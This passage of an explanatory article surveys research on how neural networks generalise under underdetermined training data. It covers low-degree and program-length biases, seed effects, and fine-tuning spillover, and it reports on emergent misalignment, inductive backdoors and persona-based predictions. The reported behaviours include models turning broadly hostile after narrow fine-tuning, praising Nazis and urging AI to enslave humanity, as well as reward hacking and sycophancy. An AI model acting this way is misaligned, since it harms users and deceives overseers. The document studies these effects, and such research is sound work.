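The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 also uses only the first two bits, so the mask does not rule it out. The mask changes which of the fitting functions training reaches, but only if it is strong. Putting the same pattern into the ordinary attention weights did not change the result, because training soon overwrote it.

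To design the mask, Ma and colleagues had to know which bits the target combines. They call this an oracle assumption and acknowledge that such knowledge is harder to get for language. Even with this knowledge, the mask did not always work. On a target made of three products, it reduced the average squared error on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4, which is still larger than the target's own average square of 4.8.

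### Where the low-degree account breaks down

Many networks follow the low-degree rule only approximately. Abbe and colleagues call a bias *leaky* if the network learns a mixture of the low-degree function and the target. They found leaks in ordinary multi-layer networks, especially at high learning rates (large steps), and in some Transformers with *causal* attention, where each position uses only itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. When the target was x₀x₁ and x₀ was always 1 in training, causal Transformers without explicit position information learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ on average. When x₁ was the constant bit, they learned almost exactly x₀. Two of the eight placements of the two bits produced a large leak. Adding position information reduced the largest leak from 0.55 to 0.17.

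The account does worse once inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin and colleagues trained a Transformer on the product x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, and made at least one of x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 in every example. The low-degree fit is still x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a moderate learning rate, the Transformer instead learned something very close to

$$\frac{x_1^2x_2^2-(x_1^2+x_2^2)+x_1x_2+(x_1+x_2)}{2},$$

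which has degree four.

| Unseen input | Target | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Degree-four polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The polynomial looks complicated, but on all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. That function fits the training data because when one input is 1, the largest possible value, the product and the smaller of the two inputs both equal the other input. Taking the smaller input is a simple rule by most standards, and polynomial degree is a poor measure of its simplicity.

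Default Transformers may be doing something similar with bits. For the missing input (−1, −1), taking the smaller bit gives −1 and the low-degree fit gives −3, and both count as wrong. Ma and colleagues report an average squared error of 1.41 across the test. If a quarter of the test inputs were of the missing kind, as in a uniform sample, the low-degree fit would have an error of 4 and the smaller-bit rule 1. An error of 1.41 would then correspond to an answer of about −1.4 on the missing inputs. The 0% accuracy therefore shows that these networks did not learn the product, but they may not have learned x₀ + x₁ − 1 either. A high learning rate is one possible reason for the difference from the earlier experiment. Pushkin and colleagues note that the low-degree result for bits came from a learning rate of 0.00001, and Ma and colleagues used rates 10 to 100 times as high.

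Even random features models can fail to learn the lowest-degree function that fits when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin and colleagues give an example in which the target and the input x₁ are both always 1 in training. A constant would fit, but the model with the activation function (1 + x)² learns 3/5 + (2/5)x₁. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, they found almost no dependence on x₁. They also prove that, under some conditions, random features models do learn the lowest-degree function if the input values are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle. The encoding of the inputs affects which function the model learns, as the choice of units does in linear regression.

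### The shortest transformer program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose a measure of simplicity designed for Transformers in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They build on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a Transformer can do, such as comparing every position with the earlier ones. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn, and each line of a program needs at most one Transformer layer. They propose that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

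They tested it on a case where its prediction differs from the low-degree account's. The input had 20 bits, this time 0 or 1, and the target was 1 only if all the bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. Half of the examples were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores any bit that never varies, so it would miss a 0 among the last five. The Transformer classified 100% of these unseen inputs correctly.

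Zhou and colleagues explain this with a one-line program that searches the whole input for a 0. An attention layer can do this search easily, and leaving out the last five positions would make the program longer. The result did not hold for simple multi-layer networks without attention. The explanation also fits the experiment with −1, 0 and 1, since "all the bits are 1" is the same as taking the smallest bit, and finding a minimum is a basic operation in RASP-L.

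The Transformer scored perfectly partly because the experimenters' target happened to be the short program. If the target had been "the first 15 bits are all 1", the training data would have been identical, but the same Transformer would have been wrong every time a 0 appeared among the last five bits.

Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input bit matters to the target. In their experiments with products of two and four bits, low-degree solutions dominated again once the input contained enough irrelevant bits. For example, with a four-bit product and one constant bit, a Transformer almost recovered the true product when there were no other bits, but moved quickly towards the low-degree fit as irrelevant bits were added. These experiments support the reply only indirectly, because they used products rather than the all-bits-are-1 target.

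Experiments on longer inputs give the program account broader support. Zhou and colleagues found that Transformers could count, sort, find the most frequent symbol and copy sequences without repeats on inputs longer than those they had trained on. These tasks all have short RASP-L programs. The Transformers failed at addition, parity and copying sequences with repeats, for which Zhou and colleagues knew no short program. They then changed the parity task so that the network had to write a running tally with labels to mark its place, which makes a short program possible. All the networks trained on inputs of up to 40 bits then solved 50-bit inputs perfectly. For the most-frequent-symbol task, they added intermediate steps that look helpful to a person but require a longer program, and performance on longer inputs fell. The program account predicted both changes, so it does more than explain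 known results.

Its weakness is that nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for a given set of examples. Zhou and colleagues concede that they can't predict how varied the data must be to rule out every unwanted short program. Program length is also only a rough guide to what is simple for a Transformer, since one layer can sometimes carry out several lines of a program.

Which function is simplest also depends on the network. In the bracket experiment, where networks could count brackets or check their nesting, Li and colleagues found that one-layer networks never learned nesting, and that two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and the others towards counting. An earlier workshop paper on this kind of task, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, reports that LSTMs consistently learned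 the nesting rule, while the rule Transformers learned varied with their settings and random seed.

### Different seeds, different functions

A *random seed* determines the random choices in training, usually the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues documented its effects in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call underdetermination *underspecification*. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. The copies' accuracies on ordinary test images were all close to 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points. They looked for differences between such models using *stress tests*, sets of inputs chosen to check for a particular behaviour. In every area they examined, the results of some stress tests depended on arbitrary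 choices such as the seed.

The same paper shows mathematically how equally good models can have different weaknesses. It considers two random features models whose first layers have different random weights and whose errors on ordinary data are practically the same. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a small shift of all the inputs, chosen to target one model, can greatly increase that model's error and leave the other's almost unchanged. In their simulations, the targeted model's error roughly tripled.

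Comparing seeds cannot reveal every case of underdetermination, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the comparison a conservative check. Linear regression from zero weights always ends at (1, 1), although infinitely many other weights fit the data. In the product experiment, all five default Transformers gave the wrong answer on the missing input. If the inductive bias is strong, separate runs can agree with each other and still all differ from the target.

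The runs of Ma and colleagues did differ on another target, the majority of three votes, each 1 or −1. Training left out the cases where the first two votes were both −1. In those cases the majority is −1 whatever the third vote is, but the minimum-degree interpolator gives 1 or −3 depending on the third vote, so its sign is right half the time. The default Transformers averaged 60% accuracy on the missing cases, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would produce those figures, which suggests that one of the five networks learned the majority rule.

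### Two multiplication tables

More runs are available for networks trained on multiplication tables. Each table gives one result for every pair of symbols, though not the result of ordinary multiplication. For example, two such tables can be built on the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. One adds the two numbers and starts again from 0 after 3, so 1 combined with 3 gives 0. The other writes the numbers in binary and puts a 1 where their digits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1 combined with 3 (01 and 11) gives 2 (10). The tables agree in 12 of the 16 cells and disagree only when both numbers are odd. If a network is trained on just those 12 cells, its training data don't determine which table they came from.

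The experiments used larger tables of the same kind, which mathematicians call *groups*. In one pair, each table had 120 symbols. The symbols in the first table stand for the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and combining two symbols means doing one reordering after the other. The symbols in the second table stand for 60 of those reorderings, each paired with a separate switch that is either on or off. The researchers matched up the symbols so that the tables agreed in 7,920 of the 14,400 cells, or 55%. They trained 100 small networks on exactly those cells, changing only the starting weights.

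| Symbols | Networks | Learned the first table | Learned the second table | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

"Learned" means that a network also filled in all the cells where the tables disagree. The 24-symbol tables have the same structure as the larger pair, with four objects instead of five. Only about ten of the 120-symbol networks succeeded, so the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be luck. The 24-symbol networks were much more likely to learn the first table, with about 650 learning it and 50 learning the second. Only the starting weights determined which networks learned the second.

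Most networks memorised the training cells and filled in the rest in a way that matched neither table and was usually not a mix of the two. They were still able to generalise. When the researchers trained 120-symbol networks on a random 60% of the cells where the tables agree, the networks always got the other 40% right. The networks therefore closed the sample-size gap every time, but mostly did not close the support gap.

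Other pairs of tables gave different results. When only one table was *commutative*, meaning that the order of the two symbols never matters, every network that learned either table learned the commutative one. That fits a preference for simplicity, but the researchers found no measure of the tables themselves that consistently predicted which one networks would tend to learn. With another pair, both commutative, no network learned either table.

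They also tried three measures of the trained networks from the 10,000 runs. The first was the final training loss, which still varied a little among networks with perfect training accuracy. The second was the *weight norm*, the overall size of the weights. The third was the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when more of the possible small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. All three were somewhat predictive. Networks that learned the more popular table tended to have low values on each. Those that learned the rarer one tended to have a higher loss and learning coefficient, though both were still typically lower than in networks that learned neither. However, many networks that learned neither table also had a low loss and a low coefficient, perhaps because they had found some other simple function. The final loss and the learning coefficient were also so closely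 correlated that the experiment could not separate their effects.

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, the researchers made small random changes to the weights at different points in training, then continued training. These changes could alter which table the network learned only if they were made early enough. The outcome was fixed well before the network's answers on the disputed cells showed which table it would learn.

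A network that has learned one table can lose it even when all its later training data fits that table. The researchers trained 120-symbol networks on random cells from the whole first table until they had learned all of it, then continued with only the cells where both tables agree. Of these networks, 7% began to make mistakes on the cells where the tables differ, while still answering all the agreed cells correctly. When the researchers started with the second table instead, the figure was 8%. A few of the networks that had lost the first table later recovered it, although the training data still fitted both tables.

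## How earlier training steers what fine-tuning teaches

The small networks that learned multiplication tables started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little. When several functions fit the fine-tuning data, the one the model learns therefore depends on what the pretrained model can already express easily.

Linear regression shows how a small change spreads. Suppose a model predicts w·x, and fine-tuning on a single input a has to raise the output by r. Gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of a, so the output on any other input b changes by

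$$r\,\frac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}.$$

If a = (1, 1) and r = 1, the output for (3, 0) rises by 1.5, even though (3, 0) is not in the training data. The output for (1, −1) stays the same because that input is perpendicular to a.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, extend this to networks, where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. They call the change on other inputs *spillover* and prove that, under some smoothness conditions,

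$$\text{spillover}\;\ge\;c\left(\frac{\gamma R}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

R is the total correction that the fine-tuning examples require, σ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit change in the weights, and c is a constant. γ² is the smallest average squared change in the outputs on the other inputs that can result from moving the weights a distance of 1 in a direction the fine-tuning examples can push them. Keeping the weights close to their starting values is therefore not enough to prevent spillover, because even a short step can be in a direction that affects the outputs on other inputs.

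The theorem covers squared error and small fine-tuning sets, and the bound weakens as the set grows. It also doesn't specify what the new outputs will be. We can make a rough guess from the regression with mismatched units, where the input that was ten times larger got 99% of the effect. For the same reason, if pretraining has given some concept a strong representation, fine-tuning may change behaviour through that concept even when a narrower one would fit the data.

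### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case is from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each training response was code with an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology and declared that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

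The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since only the requests differed in that second control, Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its responses. An assistant resembles a malicious character when it slips a security hole into a stranger's program, but not when it supplies an example for a class.

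The format of the questions matters too. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on continuations of number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, so numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. The fine-tuned model's misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts.

### The narrow solution and the general one

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice in at least two ways. It can give bad answers only to medical questions, or it can give bad answers to everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues wanted to know why training tends towards the general behaviour, so they first had to produce a model that had learned the narrow one.

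It was hard to train the model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not solve the problem. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and when the share was low enough to prevent broad misalignment, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

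The researchers succeeded when they penalised changes outside medicine. Their loss included the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on advice about other topics.

| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
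| Bad medical advice with KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, the model could also score 0% on the general questions, but it had still learned the general solution, too weakly to affect its score. When the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made, broad misalignment appeared.

They then compared narrow and general solutions in three kinds of fine-tuning, all at one middle layer. The simplest was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text). The other two were a smaller and a larger version of *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

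*Efficiency* means reaching a low loss with a small change. To measure it, the researchers scaled each solution by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger overall size to reach their lowest loss, and even then each had a higher loss than the general one.

*Stability* means keeping a low loss under disturbance. The researchers replaced a solution x with

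$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x+\varepsilon\,y,$$

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. The narrow solution was unstable in a second sense as well: when training continued without the KL penalty, the model went back to being broadly misaligned.

The last comparison is of *influence* on pretraining text, which is roughly how much a direction in the network matters for predicting such text. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment had more influence than narrow misalignment. In a related measurement that is easier to interpret, the general solution moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original model's, in KL divergence, as the narrow one did, on both medical and general questions. That is surprising for the medical questions, where both solutions are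 supposed to do the same thing.

Changing the learning rate does not seem to lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, and none gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss.

### Why the general solution fits better

The general solution's lower loss is surprising, because an ideal narrow model would answer every medical question exactly as the general model does and so have the same loss on purely medical data. In linear regression started from zero, all the candidate solutions likewise fitted the data equally well, each perfectly, and training found the one with the smallest weights. Here the general solution has smaller weights and also fits better.

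One of the researchers suggested that the condition "if the question is medical" sometimes fails to trigger. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, rare failures can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose a narrow model gives the training response a probability of 0.9 on 95% of the examples, but 0.001 on the 5% where the condition fails to trigger. Its average loss is about 0.45. A general model that gives the response a probability of 0.7 on every example has a lower average loss, about 0.36, although it does worse on 95% of the examples.

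An obvious objection is that language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical. A model could treat uncertain cases as medical, and covering those cases would not require it to praise dictators.

*Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a small project posted on the forum LessWrong, tested the idea by making the condition easier to detect. Each training conversation on bad medical advice began with a fixed *system prompt*, text placed before a conversation, usually to give the model instructions. In one version, the prompt was just "[FLAMINGO BURRITO]". If models fail to learn the narrow solution because its trigger is unreliable, an unmistakable trigger should help them learn it.

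Training with the odd flamingo prompt did help limit the misalignment. The model behaved almost normally on non-medical questions unless the prompt was present, in which case it was as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also gave bad answers to new medical questions with or without the prompt, so either cue was enough. The unreliable-trigger account does not explain why the model learned both cues if flamingos were the easy one and medicine the difficult one. The project trained only one model per configuration, so I would not put much weight on the details, but the result does show that a model can learn a fairly narrow condition without any KL penalty.

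### Weird generalisation

Narrow fine-tuning can also spread traits other than misalignment. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with three passes over 208 examples. Each prompt asked for the name of a bird species, and each response was a 19th-century name that people no longer use. In other conversations, the fine-tuned model then behaved as if the current year were in the 19th century. It listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889.

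The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule. Let G be "speak as in the 19th century", B "speak as in the 19th century about birds only", and D the training data. A modern assistant would hardly ever produce D, so both G and B fit far better than the original behaviour. They fit equally well as each other, so P(D|G) = P(D|B) and

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(B)} .$$

The ratio stays where it was before fine-tuning, however many bird names the model sees. Pretraining text has many 19th-century speakers and presumably no one who speaks like one only when naming birds, so G has a much higher prior. Goodman's emerald example has the same structure, with entrenchment in place of the prior.

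Betley, Cocola and colleagues stress that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and they doubt that a general theory for predicting such effects will be easy to find. They also did not measure the size or stability of the two bird solutions, whereas Soligo and colleagues did measure these for medical advice. They do have some evidence from inside a model fine-tuned on Israeli dishes. After the fine-tuning, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions, and the internal features that became more active related to Israel in general rather than to its food.

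A model can become misaligned even when its training data contains nothing objectionable. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data included 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him, but the fine-tuned model took on the character of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

A strong prior does not always determine what a model learns from fine-tuning. In the presidents experiment, the prompts contained strings of digits with a US president's number in a fixed position, and the model learned to act like that president. In "57201609", the fifth and sixth digits give 16, for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model would act like them when given their numbers.

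GPT-4.1 generalised to the missing presidents with only some random seeds. In the successful runs, accuracy on those presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no corresponding jump, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the change. GPT-4.1 had already learned the order of the presidents in pretraining, but whether fine-tuning connected the digits to that order depended on the seed.

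### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

In 2026, several groups tried to use a model's state before fine-tuning to predict how it would generalise afterwards. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a chat model has a default *persona*, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona still influences its behaviour when a system prompt asks for a different character. If so, training under a prompt close to the default should change the shared persona and affect behaviour under many other prompts, while training under a more distant prompt should mainly affect behaviour under similar prompts.

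They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions (*sycophancy*), and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones (*reward hacking*). They define *narrowness* as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, after training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins 56.0% of the time under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Reward hacking was equally common under all prompts.

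To locate a prompt's persona, Zhao and colleagues placed 10,000 web texts after the prompt and averaged the model's activations over them. They then measured the distance from this average to the one for the default prompt. The average correlation between this distance before training and narrowness after training was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

They also deliberately changed the distance. Before teaching a behaviour under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, they trained the model to respond under that prompt as it would by default. A control group received similar training with two unrelated prompts.

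| Earlier training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful Mentor made like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Two unrelated prompts | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The prediction worked very well for reward hacking. For goblins the effect was modest, even though the distance had fallen almost to zero. Nearly half of the drop in sycophancy also occurred in the control, so the additional training itself probably caused some of it. Zhao and colleagues present distance as a guide to which prompts will generalise more than others, not as an estimate of how much each will generalise. "Persona" may be too specific a term for what they measured, since the average activations would reflect any similarity between two prompts.

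Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked a similar question about facts. Suppose each continent is assigned an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. A model is fine-tuned to say that Paris's emblem is a crab and Tokyo's is a zebra, without any mention of continents. Any answer about Munich's emblem is compatible with this training data. The model will answer "crab" only if fine-tuning builds on what it already knows about continents.

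Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a *linear probe*, a classifier that can only take weighted sums, could read the continent from the model's activations at the place name. They define *pre-linearity* as the probe's accuracy on places it was not fitted to, minus a baseline close to chance. Across 70 relations, pre-linearity correlated with accuracy on the held-out subjects at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. Every model had learned its training subjects perfectly, so the differences in accuracy concern only what fine-tuning taught about the held-out subjects.

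A model's accuracy in stating the original relation predicted generalisation less well than pre-linearity did. Accuracy correlated with generalisation at 0.63 to 0.74, and this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. Controlling for accuracy barely changed the correlation for pre-linearity, which remained at 0.79 to 0.86. A model can therefore reliably say that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use that fact when it learns something new.

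The models' mistakes support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A model that says Munich's emblem is a zebra is answering as if Munich were in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers. That leaves most errors unexplained. Mehri and Schütze also did not make any relation more or less linear to test whether generalisation changed as a result, so the evidence for causation is weaker than in the persona experiments.

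Both methods describe a model at one point in training, but how a model generalises can change quickly as training continues. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the pretraining of OLMo3, an open model. One test showed the model simple addition and subtraction examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then gave it a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were steady throughout.

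Fine-tuning showed the same instability. After identical training on insecure code, some checkpoints gave more probability to misaligned answers than before, and others became slightly safer. The direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pretraining. A single further training step made almost no difference, so random jitter in the weights does not explain these changes. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that which is stronger depends on recent pretraining data. If they are right, "the model's prior" is less fixed than the Bayesian account suggests, and trainers might be able to shape it through their choice of documents.

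### Rival explanations

The most popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens an evil persona learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Boosting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakens some features, and that reactivating certain ones can realign the model. These experiments show that such features can control the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning simply switches the model to another character.

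Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is not a complete change of character. They used the original model's activations to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A complete change of character should show no such pattern, and when they told models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation was only −0.08.

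The correlations behind that average varied widely. For the evil prompt, the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so one of them looked just like a fine-tuned model. The −0.73 also makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer. Zhang and colleagues worked with individual questions and could predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores from activations before fine-tuning, which is a real effect but leaves much unexplained. When Li, Dai and colleagues reworded a prompt or added random tokens to it, distance predicted almost nothing about what happened.

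Their experiments on format are harder to explain with the persona account. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average across all the conversions they tried. They also tested Soligo and colleagues' claim that different datasets produce the same internal direction for misalignment. In OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Datasets seem to share a single direction mainly when their formats are similar.

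Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length produced most of the effect when a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately.

Two results count against the explanation that fine-tuning merely erodes earlier safety training. The secure-code control involved just as much training on code but did not produce the same misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model that had never had safety training, and it gave misaligned answers after insecure code but not after secure code. They advise caution about the exact rates because they had to put the questions inside a programming task, where a harmful answer and insecure code are sometimes the same thing. Erosion may still contribute. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry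 questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more.

Under the *chat-template hypothesis*, bad behaviour spreads across topics because of the formatting. A chat model's software wraps every conversation in the same *template*, which includes tokens that mark where the assistant's turn begins. These tokens are a constant input, like the one in linear regression whose effect merged with the intercept. If fine-tuning ties bad behaviour to them, the behaviour will appear on every topic, because every conversation contains these tokens.

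Vetter and colleagues found that documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. The chemistry answers suggest that the question-and-answer form matters more than the artificial origin. In pretrained models without chat training, the amount of misalignment depends on the fine-tuning template. *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment* describes experiments with Qwen, whose template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" when there is no other system prompt. That sentence was therefore in all 10,000 training examples, and adding or removing it at test time changed the results more than anything else the experimenter tried. The flamingo prompt worked in much the same way.

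In the most direct test, Zhao and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at the assistant marker, one layer at a time, with those of the model before fine-tuning. This removed much of the effect for behaviours that had spread widely, while replacing the activations at the system prompt did little. The system prompt mattered more for behaviours that had stayed narrow. The test covered goblins and reward hacking, not emergent misalignment. The assistant marker also comes after the user's question, so its activations contain information about the question as well as the marker. The test therefore shows where the model carries the behaviour, but not that the marker alone triggers it.

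The template cannot be the whole explanation. It is the same for every topic, so on its own it would make a model equally misaligned on all of them, but Li, Dai and colleagues found that misalignment declines with distance from the training data. They also found that rewriting their medical advice as code reduced the misalignment, even though both versions were chats between a user and an assistant.

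## Fine-tuning on data that fit two behaviours

Suppose a trainer takes a chat model that answers in whichever language the prompt asks for, and fine-tunes it on prompts that all ask for English. The model already answers these prompts in English, but fine-tuning may still change how it answers others, because "answer in the language requested" and "always answer in English" both fit the data. The trainer can't tell which one the model will follow until a prompt asks for another language.

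In 2026 a team of AI safety researchers ran many experiments of this kind, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Each experiment had an *old behaviour*, which the model showed before fine-tuning, and a *new behaviour* that it might plausibly adopt. The two behaviours were the same on the training prompts but differed on the test prompts. In the main examples, the model showed the old behaviour on at least 95% of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and that rate did not rise afterwards.

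The researchers compared four ways of training. In *off-policy* fine-tuning, the model imitates responses from another source, here usually OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In *self-distillation*, it imitates responses it wrote before training. The other two were forms of *reinforcement learning*, which scores new responses from the model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They differed in how they scored responses. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play chess, and reinforcement learning to playing one's own games without a coach. The grandmaster's moves are excellent, but they occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

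The researchers measured a switch by counting the training steps until the old behaviour fell to 50% of responses on the test prompts. They also required the model to keep more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without a condition like this, a model broken by training would count as having learned the new behaviour.

### Results with language tags and other instructions

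The simplest prompt contained an instruction to respond according to the metadata, a tag such as "[lang: English]", and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. After training with only the English tag, the model mostly answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish.

| Instruction in training | Instruction at test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tag says English | Tag says Spanish | Answers in English |
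| Tag says Spanish | Tag says English | Follows the tag |
| Tag says English, French or German | Tag says Spanish | Follows the tag |
| Tag says English, British English or Scottish English | Tag says Spanish | Answers in English |
| Solve the problem correctly | Make at least one mistake | Solves it correctly |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Follows the instruction |

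GPT-4o-mini, the target that wrote the training responses, would have followed the Spanish tag. The model also followed the tag before training, but stopped after learning from the target's samples, so it can't have copied the new behaviour from the target.

Off-policy fine-tuning caused switches most often. Self-distillation and reinforcement learning also caused some, and the two reward functions tended to succeed or fail in the same settings. The researchers did not choose their settings at random, so we can use these comparisons to rank the methods but not to estimate how often a switch would happen in general.

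The English and Spanish results show how hard it is to predict a particular case. The two experiments mirror each other, but only training on English produced a switch. One explanation is that Qwen was pretrained on far more English than Spanish, which would make "always answer in English" easier to learn. The researchers proposed this only after seeing the results, and they find it unsatisfying. It is also incomplete, because a model can learn to answer only in Spanish under other conditions. In a companion note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, the instructions themselves were in Spanish, and training at a high learning rate made the model answer in Spanish even when the instructions called for English.

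Some settings switched with one teacher model but not with another. Results also varied across random seeds, and the researchers put error bars of a factor of four on the number of steps a switch takes. Smaller Qwen models switched less often than larger ones, although the researchers had expected larger models to be more likely to keep their old behaviour.

### Ignored flags

Many of the settings used a *flag*, a value in the prompt that selects one of two instructions. For example, a prompt might contain an instruction to write like a seven-year-old if x is below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, followed by a value of x. In training, x was always below 0.9. After off-policy fine-tuning, the model almost always wrote like a seven-year-old, whatever the value of x. Using the current year as the flag gave the same result.

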